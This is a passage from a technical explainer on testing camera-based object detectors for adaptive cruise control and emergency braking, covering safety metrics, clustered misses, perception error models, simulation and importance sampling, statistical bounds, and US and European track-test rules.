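with v and t as in the stopping-distance formula. If the detector first reports the vehicle at 50 m, a car at 100 km/h with a delay of 0.5 s needs 10.7 m/s², well above the 8 m/s² in the requirements. For false detections, the measure adds up the speed the car would lose, so a phantom that lasts for many seconds scores worse than a brief one. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds that the study chose for critical ones. The filter for possible collisions ignored lanes, however, and among missed cars in nuScenes that the study rated critical, roughly 90 percent were outside the ego vehicle's path.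 Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding failures worth a closer look and say they cannot replace closed-loop tests.

Another approach scores the braking decision. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) feeds detections to a controller that chooses between keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. Its detector first examines the whole image at low resolution, then looks closely at the detected objects on which the choice depends and at places where an unseen object would change it. In about 98 percent of frames, this led to the same choice as examining the whole image at higher resolution, and it used about a quarter of the pixels. Both detectors can miss the same car, so agreement between them is weak evidence of safety. If labels were the reference instead, the comparison would count the frames in which the car should brake but would not, and those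 in which it would brake unnecessarily.

### Whether offline scores predict collisions

In the final version of their paper, published in 2024, Liao and colleagues connected 12 camera detectors to an AEB function in simulation and ran each 100 times. Schreier and colleagues had earlier run 16 lidar detectors in simulated city traffic. Both groups then calculated the correlation between each offline score and the number or rate of collisions, where a value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation.

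| Offline score | Liao and colleagues, 12 camera detectors | Schreier and colleagues, 16 lidar detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| NDS | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.81 | not tested |
| Mean of NDS and USC | 0.93 | not tested |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | not tested | 0.96 |
| Average change in the planned path | not tested | 0.77 |

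USC alone did no better than NDS, and only the combination did noticeably better. With 12 detectors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.98 for the combination and from 0.21 to 0.91 for average precision, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The simulation also used only one scenario, parking with a pedestrian, which is very different from a stopped car on a motorway. Schreier and colleagues tested each of eight designs twice, once after half the training time. This widens the range of detector quality, which makes high correlations easier to obtain. They used a single planner and warn that other planners may depend on different cues. Their last row gives reason to be cautious about scoring detectors only by what a planner does with their output.

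A follow-up, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), changed the training of a network that both detects objects and plans a path, to penalize errors on the near side of an object more heavily. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, but NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. Choosing the network by NDS would therefore have ruled out the safer planner. However, the study checked these paths against nuScenes recordings, not in a closed loop.

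Other recent work tests complete driving programs instead of detectors. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the best offline measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score in simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found a correlation of 0.90 for a composite score with safety terms, but only 0.45 for the part of it that counts collisions. The paper attributes the lower figure to a ceiling effect, in which the methods all score so well that the measure hardly separates them. The same could happen with detectors good enough for a production car. It seems reasonable to use offline scores to reject weak detectors, but none of these correlations shows how high a detector's score must be to accept it.

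### Misses in a row

A miss rate doesn't measure how misses cluster. At 20 frames a second, ten misses in a row last half a second. With a miss rate of 5 percent, the chance that any given ten consecutive frames are all misses is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, if frames are independent, but 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2 percent, if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9.

| | Independent misses | A miss follows a miss with probability 0.9 |
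|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Average length of a run | 1.05 frames | 10 frames |
| Runs longer than four frames | 1 in 160,000 | 2 in 3 |
| Ten given frames all missed | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 50 |

If the ten frames fall just when the car has to start braking, and the tracker does not bridge them, the car travels another 13.9 m at 100 km/h before it brakes. Instead of stopping just short of the vehicle, it hits it at about 54 km/h.

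Voting over several frames does not help much. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) models an emergency braking system that accepts an obstacle if the detector found it in at least two of the last three frames. This vote would cut a miss rate of 5 percent to 0.7 percent if misses were independent, but with the clustered misses in the table, the rate stays at 5 percent. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the correlation between frames to the weather and to the car's similar position in successive frames.

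Real runs of misses can be much longer. Kaul and colleagues describe a vehicle almost directly ahead for which a detector using lidar and camera produced no matching box for about 16 seconds. Another vehicle was missed for 38 labeled frames in a row, at two frames a second. Their rule counts a box more than 2 m off as a miss, so the detector may have detected something there. Even so, if each miss had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another at ten frames a second, only about one run in 20 million would last 16 seconds. Something about that vehicle or scene probably caused the detector to fail throughout.

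Clustering also makes the estimated miss rate less precise. Under the pattern in the table, 18 consecutive frames provide about as much information on the miss rate as one independent frame, so 10,000 frames provide about as much as 560 independent ones.

### What a confidence score is worth

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a vehicle. To check this, engineers sort the test boxes into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct boxes. If only 82 percent of the boxes scored around 0.9 are correct, the detector is overconfident in that band by 8 percentage points. A common correction rescales all scores with one constant fitted on the validation set. This rescaling leaves the order of the boxes unchanged and cannot recover a vehicle that the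 detector missed.

Poor calibration also complicates comparisons between detectors. Kaul and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for all their detectors and note that it gave each one a different balance of precision and recall.

Calibration needs the same breakdown by conditions as recall, because a good average can hide poor calibration in one condition. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.8 to 1,000 boxes, 800 from daylight and 200 from night. If 90 percent of the daylight boxes and 40 percent of the night boxes are correct, 800 of the 1,000 are correct and calibration looks perfect, even though the night boxes are correct only half as often as their score indicates.

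A score is even weaker evidence on images unlike the training data, because training fits the scores to the training images and does not force them to be low on others. The detector may give an overturned trailer a high score as a bridge, or it may draw no box at all, leaving no low score to trigger an alarm. A separate monitor should detect unfamiliar images.

### Building a perception error model

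A perception error model describes how often and how badly the detector errs in each situation, so a simulator can reproduce those errors without rendering realistic images. Building one starts with a table with a row for every labeled vehicle in every frame. Each row records the conditions, whether the detector found the vehicle and, if so, the error in the estimated distance.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) trained a small network to predict a camera detector's chance of finding an obstacle in images from KITTI, a public traffic dataset. They used 37,498 labeled obstacles, and the network's inputs were each obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. Given one obstacle that the detector had found and one it had missed, the network gave the found one the higher chance about 78 percent of the time,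 compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its prediction error (cross-entropy) was only 13 percent below that of a model that always predicts the average detection rate. The labels evidently omit much of what determines detection, and Innes and Ramamoorthy name weather, time of day and reflections as likely causes.

This gap affects more than accuracy. Glare that the labels omit can last for a whole approach, but a model that draws each frame separately turns it into scattered, independent misses. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore made the chance of detection depend on recent detections as well as on distance. The simplest version needs two numbers for each set of conditions, the miss rate m and the probability s that a miss follows a miss. The probability that a miss follows a detection is then

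r = m × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − m)

For m = 0.05 and s = 0.9, r is 0.0053. The model can also sample a difficulty level once per approach, based on the variation between recorded approaches, to account for vehicles that the detector misses for the entire approach.

Distance errors need similar treatment. The model should sample the error caused by a wrong assumed height once per approach, and sample the remaining error anew in every frame. If it resampled the height-related error in every frame, the simulated tracker would average that error out, which the tracker in the car cannot do.

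False detections need a separate model because a table of labeled vehicles includes only real vehicles. Innes and Ramamoorthy's model omits false detections for this reason. Engineers can count false detections in recordings of clear road and measure how long they last, but a set of labeled images is far from enough to confirm a rate as low as one false braking event in 2.3 million km.

Before using the model, the engineers should test it on recordings they did not use to fit it. They generate many artificial approaches with the model and compare them with the recorded ones by the distance of first confirmed detection, the longest run of misses and the largest overestimate of distance. A model with the right miss rate but runs of misses that are too short fails this comparison, and using it in simulation would make the car look safer than it is.

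## Running the single-lead-vehicle test in simulation

In a closed-loop test, the detector's output drives the car, which changes what the camera sees next. The simplest test has only one other road user, a lead vehicle that is stopped, slower or braking. Even this test can expose failures that recordings do not contain. For example, hard braking dips the car's nose and tilts the camera towards the road. A system might calculate distance from the point where a stopped vehicle's tyres meet the road, using a camera 1.4 m above the ground with a focal length of 1,200 pixels. At 62 m, that point lies 27 pixels below the horizon in the image. A one-degree tilt moves it up by 21 pixels. Unless the system corrects for the tilt, it then calculates a distance of about 270 m, and the controller may release the brakes.

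### Setting up the runs

Engineers first script the lead vehicle so that it behaves the same way in every run, regardless of what the ego vehicle does. A stopped lead vehicle mainly tests how early the detector finds it, and a slower one tests the estimate of closing speed. A lead vehicle that brakes after the ego vehicle has been following it steadily tests the system's delay and the following gap.

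The US standard's starting distance of 139 m is too short for the ACC in the requirements table, which has to detect the lead vehicle at 160 m. Starting the run at 250 m gives the detector more than three seconds to find the vehicle before that point.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a logical scenario, which gives each parameter a range, from a concrete scenario, which gives each parameter a single value. A logical scenario for the motorway example could look like this.

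| Parameter | Example range | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 60 to 130 km/h | Stopping distance |
| Lead speed | 0 to 80 km/h, or equal to ego speed if the lead brakes | Estimate of closing speed |
| Lead deceleration | 0 to 8 m/s² | Delay and controller |
| Starting gap | 250 m, or 0.8 to 2.2 s if the lead brakes | Detection range and following distance |
| Curvature | Straight to a 500 m radius | Choice of target |
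| Light | Noon, low sun, dusk, night | Misses |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog | Misses and braking distance |

A grid with five values for each of the seven parameters would take 78,125 runs. Random sampling draws a new value for every parameter in every run, so 300 runs test 300 ego speeds instead of five. It also lets the engineers calculate how much confidence a result with no failures justifies.

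Rain needs extra runs because it affects both the camera image and the grip of the tyres. In the example, an emergency stop takes 62 m on a dry road and 91 m on a wet one, so a collision in the rain may have nothing to do with the detector. Engineers can separate the two effects by repeating the run with rain in the image and a dry road, then with a clear image and a wet road. They also need runs with no vehicle in the lane, because a system that brakes when the lane is empty would otherwise pass every time.

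### Perfect perception as the baseline

The engineers run each concrete scenario twice, with the same random seed. In the first run, the controller receives the true positions from the simulator, a setting known as perfect perception. In the second, it receives the detector's output.

If a collision occurs even with perfect perception, the detector did not cause it. The controller may be badly tuned, or its limits may be too tight. Suppose an ACC can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² and follows at 22 m, the shortest gap the ISO standard allows at 100 km/h. Even with exact position data, it will hit a lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². In other scenarios, such as when a stopped vehicle first comes into view 40 m ahead, no controller could stop in time.

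If the car collides only in the run with the detector, the difference is due to perception. Detector errors can also prevent a collision. A detector that underestimates the distance to other vehicles makes the car brake early, which can hide a weak controller. If the team then corrects the detector's distances, the car starts to collide.

The perfect-perception run should keep the normal camera and detector delay. Otherwise the comparison mixes delay with detection errors. Engineers can then add delay separately, as one of several errors. Suppose AEB triggers when the estimated gap falls to 70 m and reaches full braking of 8 m/s² after 0.5 s.

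| What the controller receives | Result at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| True positions | Stops 7.9 m short |
| Distances 2 m too long | Stops 5.9 m short |
| Four missed frames, starting at 70 m | Stops 2.3 m short |
| True positions, 0.1 s later than usual | Stops 5.1 m short |
| All three errors together | Hits the vehicle at about 23 km/h |

Each error is harmless alone, so testing them separately would not reveal the collision. To find the causes of the collision, engineers repeat the failed run and remove one error at a time. Removing either the misses or the extra delay prevents it, but if they remove only the range error, the car still hits the vehicle at about 10 km/h. With a real detector in the loop, they can replace parts of its output with true values, for example by inserting the true box in frames where the detector missed the vehicle, or by correcting its distances while keeping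 its misses.

The log of a single run gives good clues to the cause of a failure. If the first confirmed detection comes at 50 m and the car brakes immediately, the detector was late. If the car detected the vehicle in time but began braking at a true gap of 60 m while its estimate was 70 m, the range error caused the late braking. If the detection and the distance estimate were both right, engineers look for a delay between the brake command and the deceleration.

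The test is also good for measuring the effect of weather on one known target, since everything else can stay the same. It includes no cut-ins or other traffic, so it cannot show how the system handles them.

### Adaptive cruise control with frequent misses

Yan and colleagues tested ACC controllers in a simulation with one lead vehicle, using a perception error model instead of images. Perception switches at random between working normally and missing the vehicle. During a miss, the controller gets no information about the gap, and the noise on the relative speed doubles.

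A miss lasts a quarter of a second on average in all three settings. Between misses, perception works for an average of 2 s in the two settings with few misses and a third of a second in the one with many. Perception therefore misses the vehicle 11 percent of the time in the settings with few misses and 43 percent of the time in the other.

They compared their controller with the intelligent driver model (a standard formula for car following), a rule-based controller, and a learning-based controller.

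| Setting | Yan and colleagues' controller | Learning-based | Intelligent driver model | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lead, few misses | Stable, most accurate, smoothest | Stable, quick to settle, jerky | Stable, slower to settle | Stable, slowest to settle |
| Varying lead, few misses | Stable and accurate | Equally accurate, jerky | Much less accurate | Much less accurate |
| Varying lead, many misses | Stable, slightly slower to settle | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

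With many misses, three controllers became unstable, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. The lead vehicle behaved as it did in the setting with a varying lead and few misses, so the additional misses explain the failures. But no run combined a steady lead with many misses, so it is unclear whether the misses alone would have caused the failures. There was also no run with perfect perception.

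The test setup favors the new controller because its designers computed its settings from the exact miss rates and noise levels used in the simulation. They acknowledge that these values may vary with weather, traffic and light, and that real systems also make other errors, such as a constant bias. The controller also switches to a separate rule during a miss, ignoring the gap and matching the lead vehicle's speed. To do this it must detect the miss, but a real ACC that loses its target cannot easily distinguish a missed vehicle from one that has left the lane.

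A camera that misses the vehicle would not measure its relative speed either. Yan and colleagues assume that it would, on the grounds that the lead vehicle's speed is constant, but that speed varies in two of the three settings. The tests were also run at low speeds, with the lead vehicle starting at 18 km/h and the ego vehicle at 3.6 km/h, 10 m behind. A car at 100 km/h approaching a stopped vehicle has far less time to recover from a miss.

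The mathematical guarantee limits only the average squared error in gap and speed, so occasional large errors are still possible. If the root-mean-square error of the gap were 1 m, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee only that the error reaches 5 m, the full desired gap, at most 4 percent of the time. The true share could be much smaller, but the guarantee does not show this.

### Searching for a collision

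A good system rarely collides, so random runs may all end safely without showing where it would fail. Falsification searches for a failing case. Engineers write a safety requirement, such as "the gap is always more than 2 m", as a formula. They often use signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each run gets a score, which in this example is the smallest gap minus 2 m. An optimizer changes the speeds, light and other parameters to lower the score, and a negative score means the run violated the requirement.

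A camera is difficult to test because it has so many possible inputs. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, note that a color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can have 256 to the power of 1.8 million values. They therefore split the search for failures in an AEB system in two. They first ran the car model with an image classifier that is always right and with one that is always wrong. Perception does not matter in scenarios where the car is safe with both, and better perception would not help where it fails with both, so a second program searched for misclassified images only in scenarios where the two results differed. Finally, they ran the car model with those misclassifications to check whether any led to a violation.

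For a car at 100 km/h, a stopped vehicle that first appears at 40 m would fall outside the search, because the car hits it whether or not the detector sees it. A lead vehicle 200 m ahead that is pulling away would also fall outside, because the car would not hit it even if the detector missed it. Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on AEB models with several neural networks and described it as the first to falsify such requirements for a closed loop with learned components. They also stressed that such a search cannot be expected to prove a system correct.

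Later work made the search faster. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) tested a car that braked using a YOLOv5 camera detector and lidar. Their program learned which scenario parameters tended to cause failures and which of 16 simulator settings it could simplify without changing the outcome. Failures occurred in 17 percent of runs with random scenarios at full quality and in 74 percent of runs with learned scenarios at simplified settings. Each simplified run took a quarter of the time, so the program found failures about 18 times faster.

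A system that fails in 17 percent of random runs is far less reliable than a production car, and one-in-a-million failures would be much harder to learn from. The simplifications also removed effects that matter for a detector. The fastest version switched off shadows and updated the simulation twice a second instead of ten times. At 100 km/h, the car travels 13.9 m between such updates, so the simulation could not reproduce four consecutive missed frames at 20 frames a second. Schlichting and colleagues checked the simplified simulator against the full-quality one, not against real driving.

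Finding many failures does not show how safe the car is. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. A search can likewise find many faults that rarely cause failures and miss one that causes them more often. To decide which faults to fix first, the team needs to know how often each would cause a failure on the road.

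### Estimating the probability of a rare collision

Importance sampling estimates that probability by making failures more common in the simulation, then correcting for it:

estimated probability = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (p ÷ q) over all runs that collide

N is the number of runs. For each run, p is its probability with the real detector's error rates, and q is its probability with the altered rates used in the simulation.

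Suppose the car collides only if the detector misses ten given frames in a row, and it misses each frame independently with a probability of 5 percent. The true probability of a collision is about 1 in 10 trillion, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce one. If the simulation raises the miss rate to 80 percent, about 107 of 1,000 runs collide. The simulation then weights each collision by (0.05 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰, or about 9 in 10 trillion, and the average over all 1,000 runs is typically within about 10 percent of the true value.

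Innes and Ramamoorthy applied this method to automated braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using their perception error model of a camera detector. The ego vehicle follows 15 m behind another car at 70 km/h until the front car stops abruptly. The ego vehicle brakes when it detects an obstacle within 10 m, and a run counts as a crash if the measured distance falls below 2 m. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, the program gradually raised the miss rate and learned at which distances a miss was most dangerous.

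| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10,000 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Detection rate fixed at 50 percent, 100 runs | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection rate fixed at 50 percent, 1,000 runs | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive, 100 runs after learning | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed rate produced the most crashes but the worst estimate, because nearly all of those crashes involved so many misses that the real detector would almost never produce them. The adaptive method left the detection rate almost unchanged at long distances and lowered it only where a miss could cause a crash. Its estimate is still rough, with a standard error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and no one can check it by brute force.

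The error model is a larger source of doubt because it leaves out long runs of misses from causes such as glare. If glare made the detector miss the vehicle throughout one approach in a million, the real crash probability would be at least 200 million times the estimate. Importance sampling cannot correct this, since it estimates the probability under the error model it is given. The braking rule is also too simple for the motorway example, where braking at 10 m would start 52 m too late.

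Cleaveland and colleagues also studied braking with a YOLOv3 detector in CARLA, but they ran the detector on rendered images. The car approached a stationary red Toyota Prius from 160 m at 72 km/h. In 20 of 300 runs it came within 5 m, which they counted as a crash, for a crash rate of 6.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 10 percent). This rate is about 13 orders of magnitude above Innes and Ramamoorthy's estimate. The two numbers do not measure the same thing, because the scenarios, controllers and training images all differed, but a gap this large shows that a crash probability is hard to interpret without its assumptions.

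Cleaveland and colleagues also calculated the crash probability by examining every possible path through a simplified model of the car. They took the model's detection rates from 500 separate runs. They assumed "monotonic safety", meaning that starting farther away or driving more slowly is never more dangerous. This assumption made the calculation about ten times faster, and it still gave a lower probability of safety than the simulated runs.

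A longer starting gap or a lower speed does not always make the car safer. In one small example, a car that starts 13 m from the obstacle stops safely 31.5 percent of the time, while one that starts at 14 m does so 29.6 percent of the time, because the detector works better up close. In another, a car at 9 m/s is safer than one at 8 m/s because it reaches the zone of hard braking sooner. Engineers therefore cannot test only the highest speed and the shortest gap and assume that everything else is safer. They also need runs on both sides of each distance at which the controller or detector changes its behavior.

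*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tested a simple ACC model behind a braking lead vehicle. The starting conditions should be safe for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². A reference calculation with 100 million ordinary runs put the collision probability at 0.845 percent. Importance sampling approached that value quickly, while bounds from ordinary sampling varied widely. This supports the statistical method, but the model had no camera and collisions were not very rare.

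Subset simulation instead splits a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million collision might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability given the one before. For example, one step might be stopping with less than 8 m to spare, and the next stopping with less than 5 m. At a thousand runs per step, this would take 6,000 runs instead of many millions. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' views, reports that industry already uses similar techniques. The practitioners saw the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation.

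### What a clean result proves

If the probability of a collision in each run is p, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 runs without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 1 percent. If one run ends in a collision, getting the same bound takes about 470 runs in total. Showing that fewer than one run in a million ends in a collision takes about 3 million runs without a collision.

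Some reports use a Bayesian estimate instead. The version in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which leads to

estimated probability = (failures + 1) ÷ (runs + 2)

For 300 clean runs, this gives 0.33 percent, which is an average over the values that remain plausible. The 95 percent upper bound under the same assumptions is about 1 percent, so using 0.33 percent as a limit in a safety argument overstates the evidence by a factor of three.

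The team also has to restart the count whenever it changes the detector. Suppose ten successive versions each collide in 1 percent of runs, and the team tests each version in 300 new runs. The chance that at least one version passes without a collision is about 40 percent. Reporting only the successful attempt would present luck as evidence, so the team should record every attempt and fix the number of runs in advance.

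Three million runs are feasible. At 10 seconds each, they take about 350 days on one computer in real time, or three and a half days on a hundred. Making the simulated runs match what the car will meet on the road is harder. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario for scenarios drawn at random with the same frequencies as in operation, but a bound from simulation applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled.

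For example, suppose the detector misses the stopped vehicle in half of all approaches at dusk and never fails otherwise. Dusk makes up 1 percent of the simulated approaches but 5 percent of the real ones. The simulated car collides in 0.5 percent of runs, so it has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a collision. On the road, it would collide in 2.5 percent of approaches, well above the 1 percent bound that such a result seemed to establish.

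Engineers can correct for this by testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. The weighting requires data on how often drivers meet stopped vehicles at dusk, which may be scarce. Each condition also needs enough runs. Three runs at dusk without a failure would leave an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate for that condition.

### Rendered images and real ones

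All these numbers also depend on whether the detector makes the same kinds of errors in simulation as it would on the road. A detector trained on real photographs may do worse on rendered images because they differ from its training data, or better because they lack lens dirt and worn paint. Retraining it on rendered images would improve its results in the simulator, but the test would then cover a different detector from the one in the car.

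Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that simulation may not need to be photorealistic, as long as the simulated perception system makes the same errors as the real one in the same situations. A perception error model reproduces these errors without rendering images, which they say would require an order of magnitude more computation. But rendered images can reveal problems nobody labeled, such as a bridge's shadow across the stopped vehicle. It makes sense to use the error model for the millions of runs and rendered images for a smaller number in which engineers look for causes.

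According to Zhao and colleagues, the field still lacks rigorous methods for measuring a simulator's fidelity and translating it into risk. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that their results reflect the real world. Images that look more realistic to a person don't provide that evidence, because a detector may respond to different features.

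Engineers can check the simulator most directly by staging an approach to a stopped vehicle on a closed road, recording it, and rebuilding it in the simulator with the same positions, light and weather. They then run the same detector on both sets of images and compare the measures used for recorded approaches, such as the distance of first confirmed detection. If the detector confirms the vehicle at 150 m in the simulator but at 110 m in the recording, the simulator results cannot be used to show that the system meets the ACC requirement of 160 m, even if the simulated collision rate looks plausible.

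Comparing only the rates of late detection requires many real approaches. Suppose the detector is late in 8 of 200 real approaches (4 percent) and 40 of 2,000 simulated ones (2 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the real rate runs from about 1.7 to 7.7 percent, so the real rate could match the simulated rate or be almost four times as high. Comparing matched approaches frame by frame provides more information from the same 200 recordings, because it also shows when and where the real and simulated results differ.

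Engineers can decide which visual effects to check first by switching off shadows, reflections or lens effects one at a time in the simulator and seeing whether the detector's output changes. If removing shadows makes the detector find the vehicle 30 m earlier, the realism of the shadows matters, and the team should record real approaches with similar shadows. If removing an effect changes nothing, that is weaker evidence that the effect doesn't matter on the road, because the simulator may render it badly.

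The simulated car's motion needs to be compared with a real car's, separately from the camera images. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, connected physical one-tenth-scale cars to a virtual road and used an ACC controller as one of their examples. The cars move through a laboratory while the simulator supplies their sensor data, so real tyres, friction and mechanical delay affect the result. The researchers also used data from the cars to train a more accurate model of the cars' motion. The cameras are still virtual, so this approach does not narrow the gap between rendered and real images. A small model car also cannot reproduce the brakes of a full-size one, where an error of 0.1 s in the build-up of pressure changes the stopping distance from 100 km/h by 2.8 m. That delay has to be measured on the actual car.

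## Testing on a track and meeting the rules

On a test track, engineers can run the same scenario with a real camera, tyres and brakes. A robot steers the ego vehicle and holds its speed, while satellite receivers and motion sensors record the true gap to within a few centimetres. The lead vehicle is a soft target, a set of foam panels whose printed cover looks like the back of a small car and reflects radar like one. The panels come apart when a car hits them. For tests with a moving lead vehicle, the target rides on a flat motorized platform that the ego vehicle can drive over.

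The crew also chooses the overlap, the share of the ego vehicle's width that lines up with the target. With a car 1.8 m wide and an overlap of 50 percent, the target stands 0.9 m to one side. If the system's estimate of the target's position or the car's path is off by another 0.9 m, it will classify the target as outside the path.

After each run, the crew has to let the brakes cool and sometimes rebuild the target, so a track program consists of dozens or hundreds of runs instead of millions. These runs are most useful when the team chooses conditions in which the simulated car barely stopped in time, and records the detector's output as well as the result. If the car stops 3 m short of the target but detects it 40 m later than the simulation predicted, it passes the run, but the detector data show that the simulation is wrong.

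### Four sets of tests

New cars in the United States will have to meet Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024. European countries and many others apply UN Regulation 152. Euro NCAP, a European consumer program, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, publish safety ratings that have no legal force. The table covers only tests with a vehicle ahead. The Euro NCAP column describes the 2023 protocol, which a revised one replaced in January 2026.

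| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP (2023) | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped lead vehicle | 10 to 80 km/h; 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Up to 60 km/h | 10 to 80 km/h | 50, 60 and 70 km/h |
| Lead vehicle at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h; 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Up to 60 km/h | 30 to 80 km/h | None |
| Braking lead vehicle | Both at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m apart | None | Both at 50 km/h, 12 or 40 m apart | None |
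| Criterion | No contact | No contact up to 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, impact at no more than 35 km/h | Points for a lower impact speed | Points for an early warning and a lower impact speed |
| Trials | Every run must pass | Two passes in at most three runs | Checks on a sample of the maker's predicted results | Repeated runs |

All four programs run these tests in daylight on a dry road. IIHS uses a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer, but scores only the warning for the trailer. Euro NCAP varies the overlap between the two vehicles from 50 to 100 percent, whereas the US standard lines them up.

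The UN regulation and the US standard differ most in their criterion for passing. A car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 60 km/h and hits it at 35 km/h meets the UN regulation but fails the US standard. Carmakers urged NHTSA to adopt the standard used in Europe, according to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*.

### The US standard in detail

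FMVSS 127 requires AEB to work at up to 145 km/h (90 mph), but its track tests, in which the car must not touch the target, only go up to 100 km/h (62 mph). Above that speed, the system must brake but need not avoid the collision. Suppose AEB starts to react 70 m from a stopped vehicle, as in the requirements table, and braking reaches 8 m/s² half a second later. A car travelling at 100 km/h stops in time, but one travelling at 145 km/h hits the stopped vehicle at about 103 km/h.

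The 100 km/h test does not cover the example of a driver who does nothing. In the eCFR text, the tests without driver braking go up to 80 km/h. In the faster tests, a robot presses the brake pedal about a second after the collision warning, with enough force to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) without AEB, and AEB has to supply the rest of the braking. This represents a driver who reacts to the warning but brakes too weakly.

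A system could therefore pass at 80 km/h with no margin and still fail to protect an inattentive driver at 100 km/h. With the same delay and braking, the car needs 42 m to stop from 80 km/h, which corresponds to a TTC of 1.9 s. If the system triggers at the same TTC at 100 km/h and the driver does not brake, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 45 km/h. A team whose safety case includes that situation has to add its own runs at 100 km/h without the robot.

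The test with a braking lead vehicle is demanding in a different way, because the system has little time to recognize the braking. At 80 km/h, a gap of 12 m is only 0.54 s, shorter than any gap a driver can select for ACC under the ISO standard. If the lead vehicle brakes at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), the ego vehicle has about 1.4 s before it must be braking at 8 m/s², compared with 2.7 s at a gap of 40 m. The detector can easily detect a car 12 m ahead, but recognizing quickly that the car has begun to brake is difficult because the gap shrinks by only 0.6 m in the first half second.

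Two tests check for false braking. In one, the ego vehicle drives over a steel plate. In the other, it passes at 80 km/h between two parked cars, one on each side of its path. AEB may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. Otherwise the standard sets no limit on how early AEB may brake. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) removed the word "imminent" from the collision test to make clear that the test does not evaluate when AEB activates.

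The system must also detect its own malfunctions, including poor performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor, and light a warning lamp when it can no longer meet the standard. This requirement covers mud in front of the camera, but it offers little protection when a learned detector misses a stopped truck in a clear image, because such a miss is not a malfunction.

Carmakers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although the standard allows automatic deactivation in certain situations. This rule helps a safety case that relies on AEB as a backup for ACC, because drivers could not switch AEB off as they could in the BlueCruise cars.

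### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that represents most large carmakers in the United States, petitioned NHTSA in 2024 to reconsider the standard, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus. NHTSA rejected most of their requests that November.

The carmakers argued that the no-contact requirement is impracticable. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's tests of 2023 models, only one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and it did not do so on every run in the hardest condition. NHTSA replied that the law allows it to set standards that require advances in technology, and that this vehicle had nearly met the requirement without being designed for it. In three of the five tests with a braking lead vehicle, it touched the target at about 5 km/h or less, and it avoided contact in all the other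 tests. It also cost less than the average new car.

NHTSA also cited progress in the IIHS test, where the share of vehicles that avoided a stopped car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10 percent for the 2023 model year to 56 percent for 2024. This rapid improvement supports the agency's view that carmakers can adapt, but it does not show whether the cars became better at detecting vehicles in general or their makers tuned them for a test they knew was coming.

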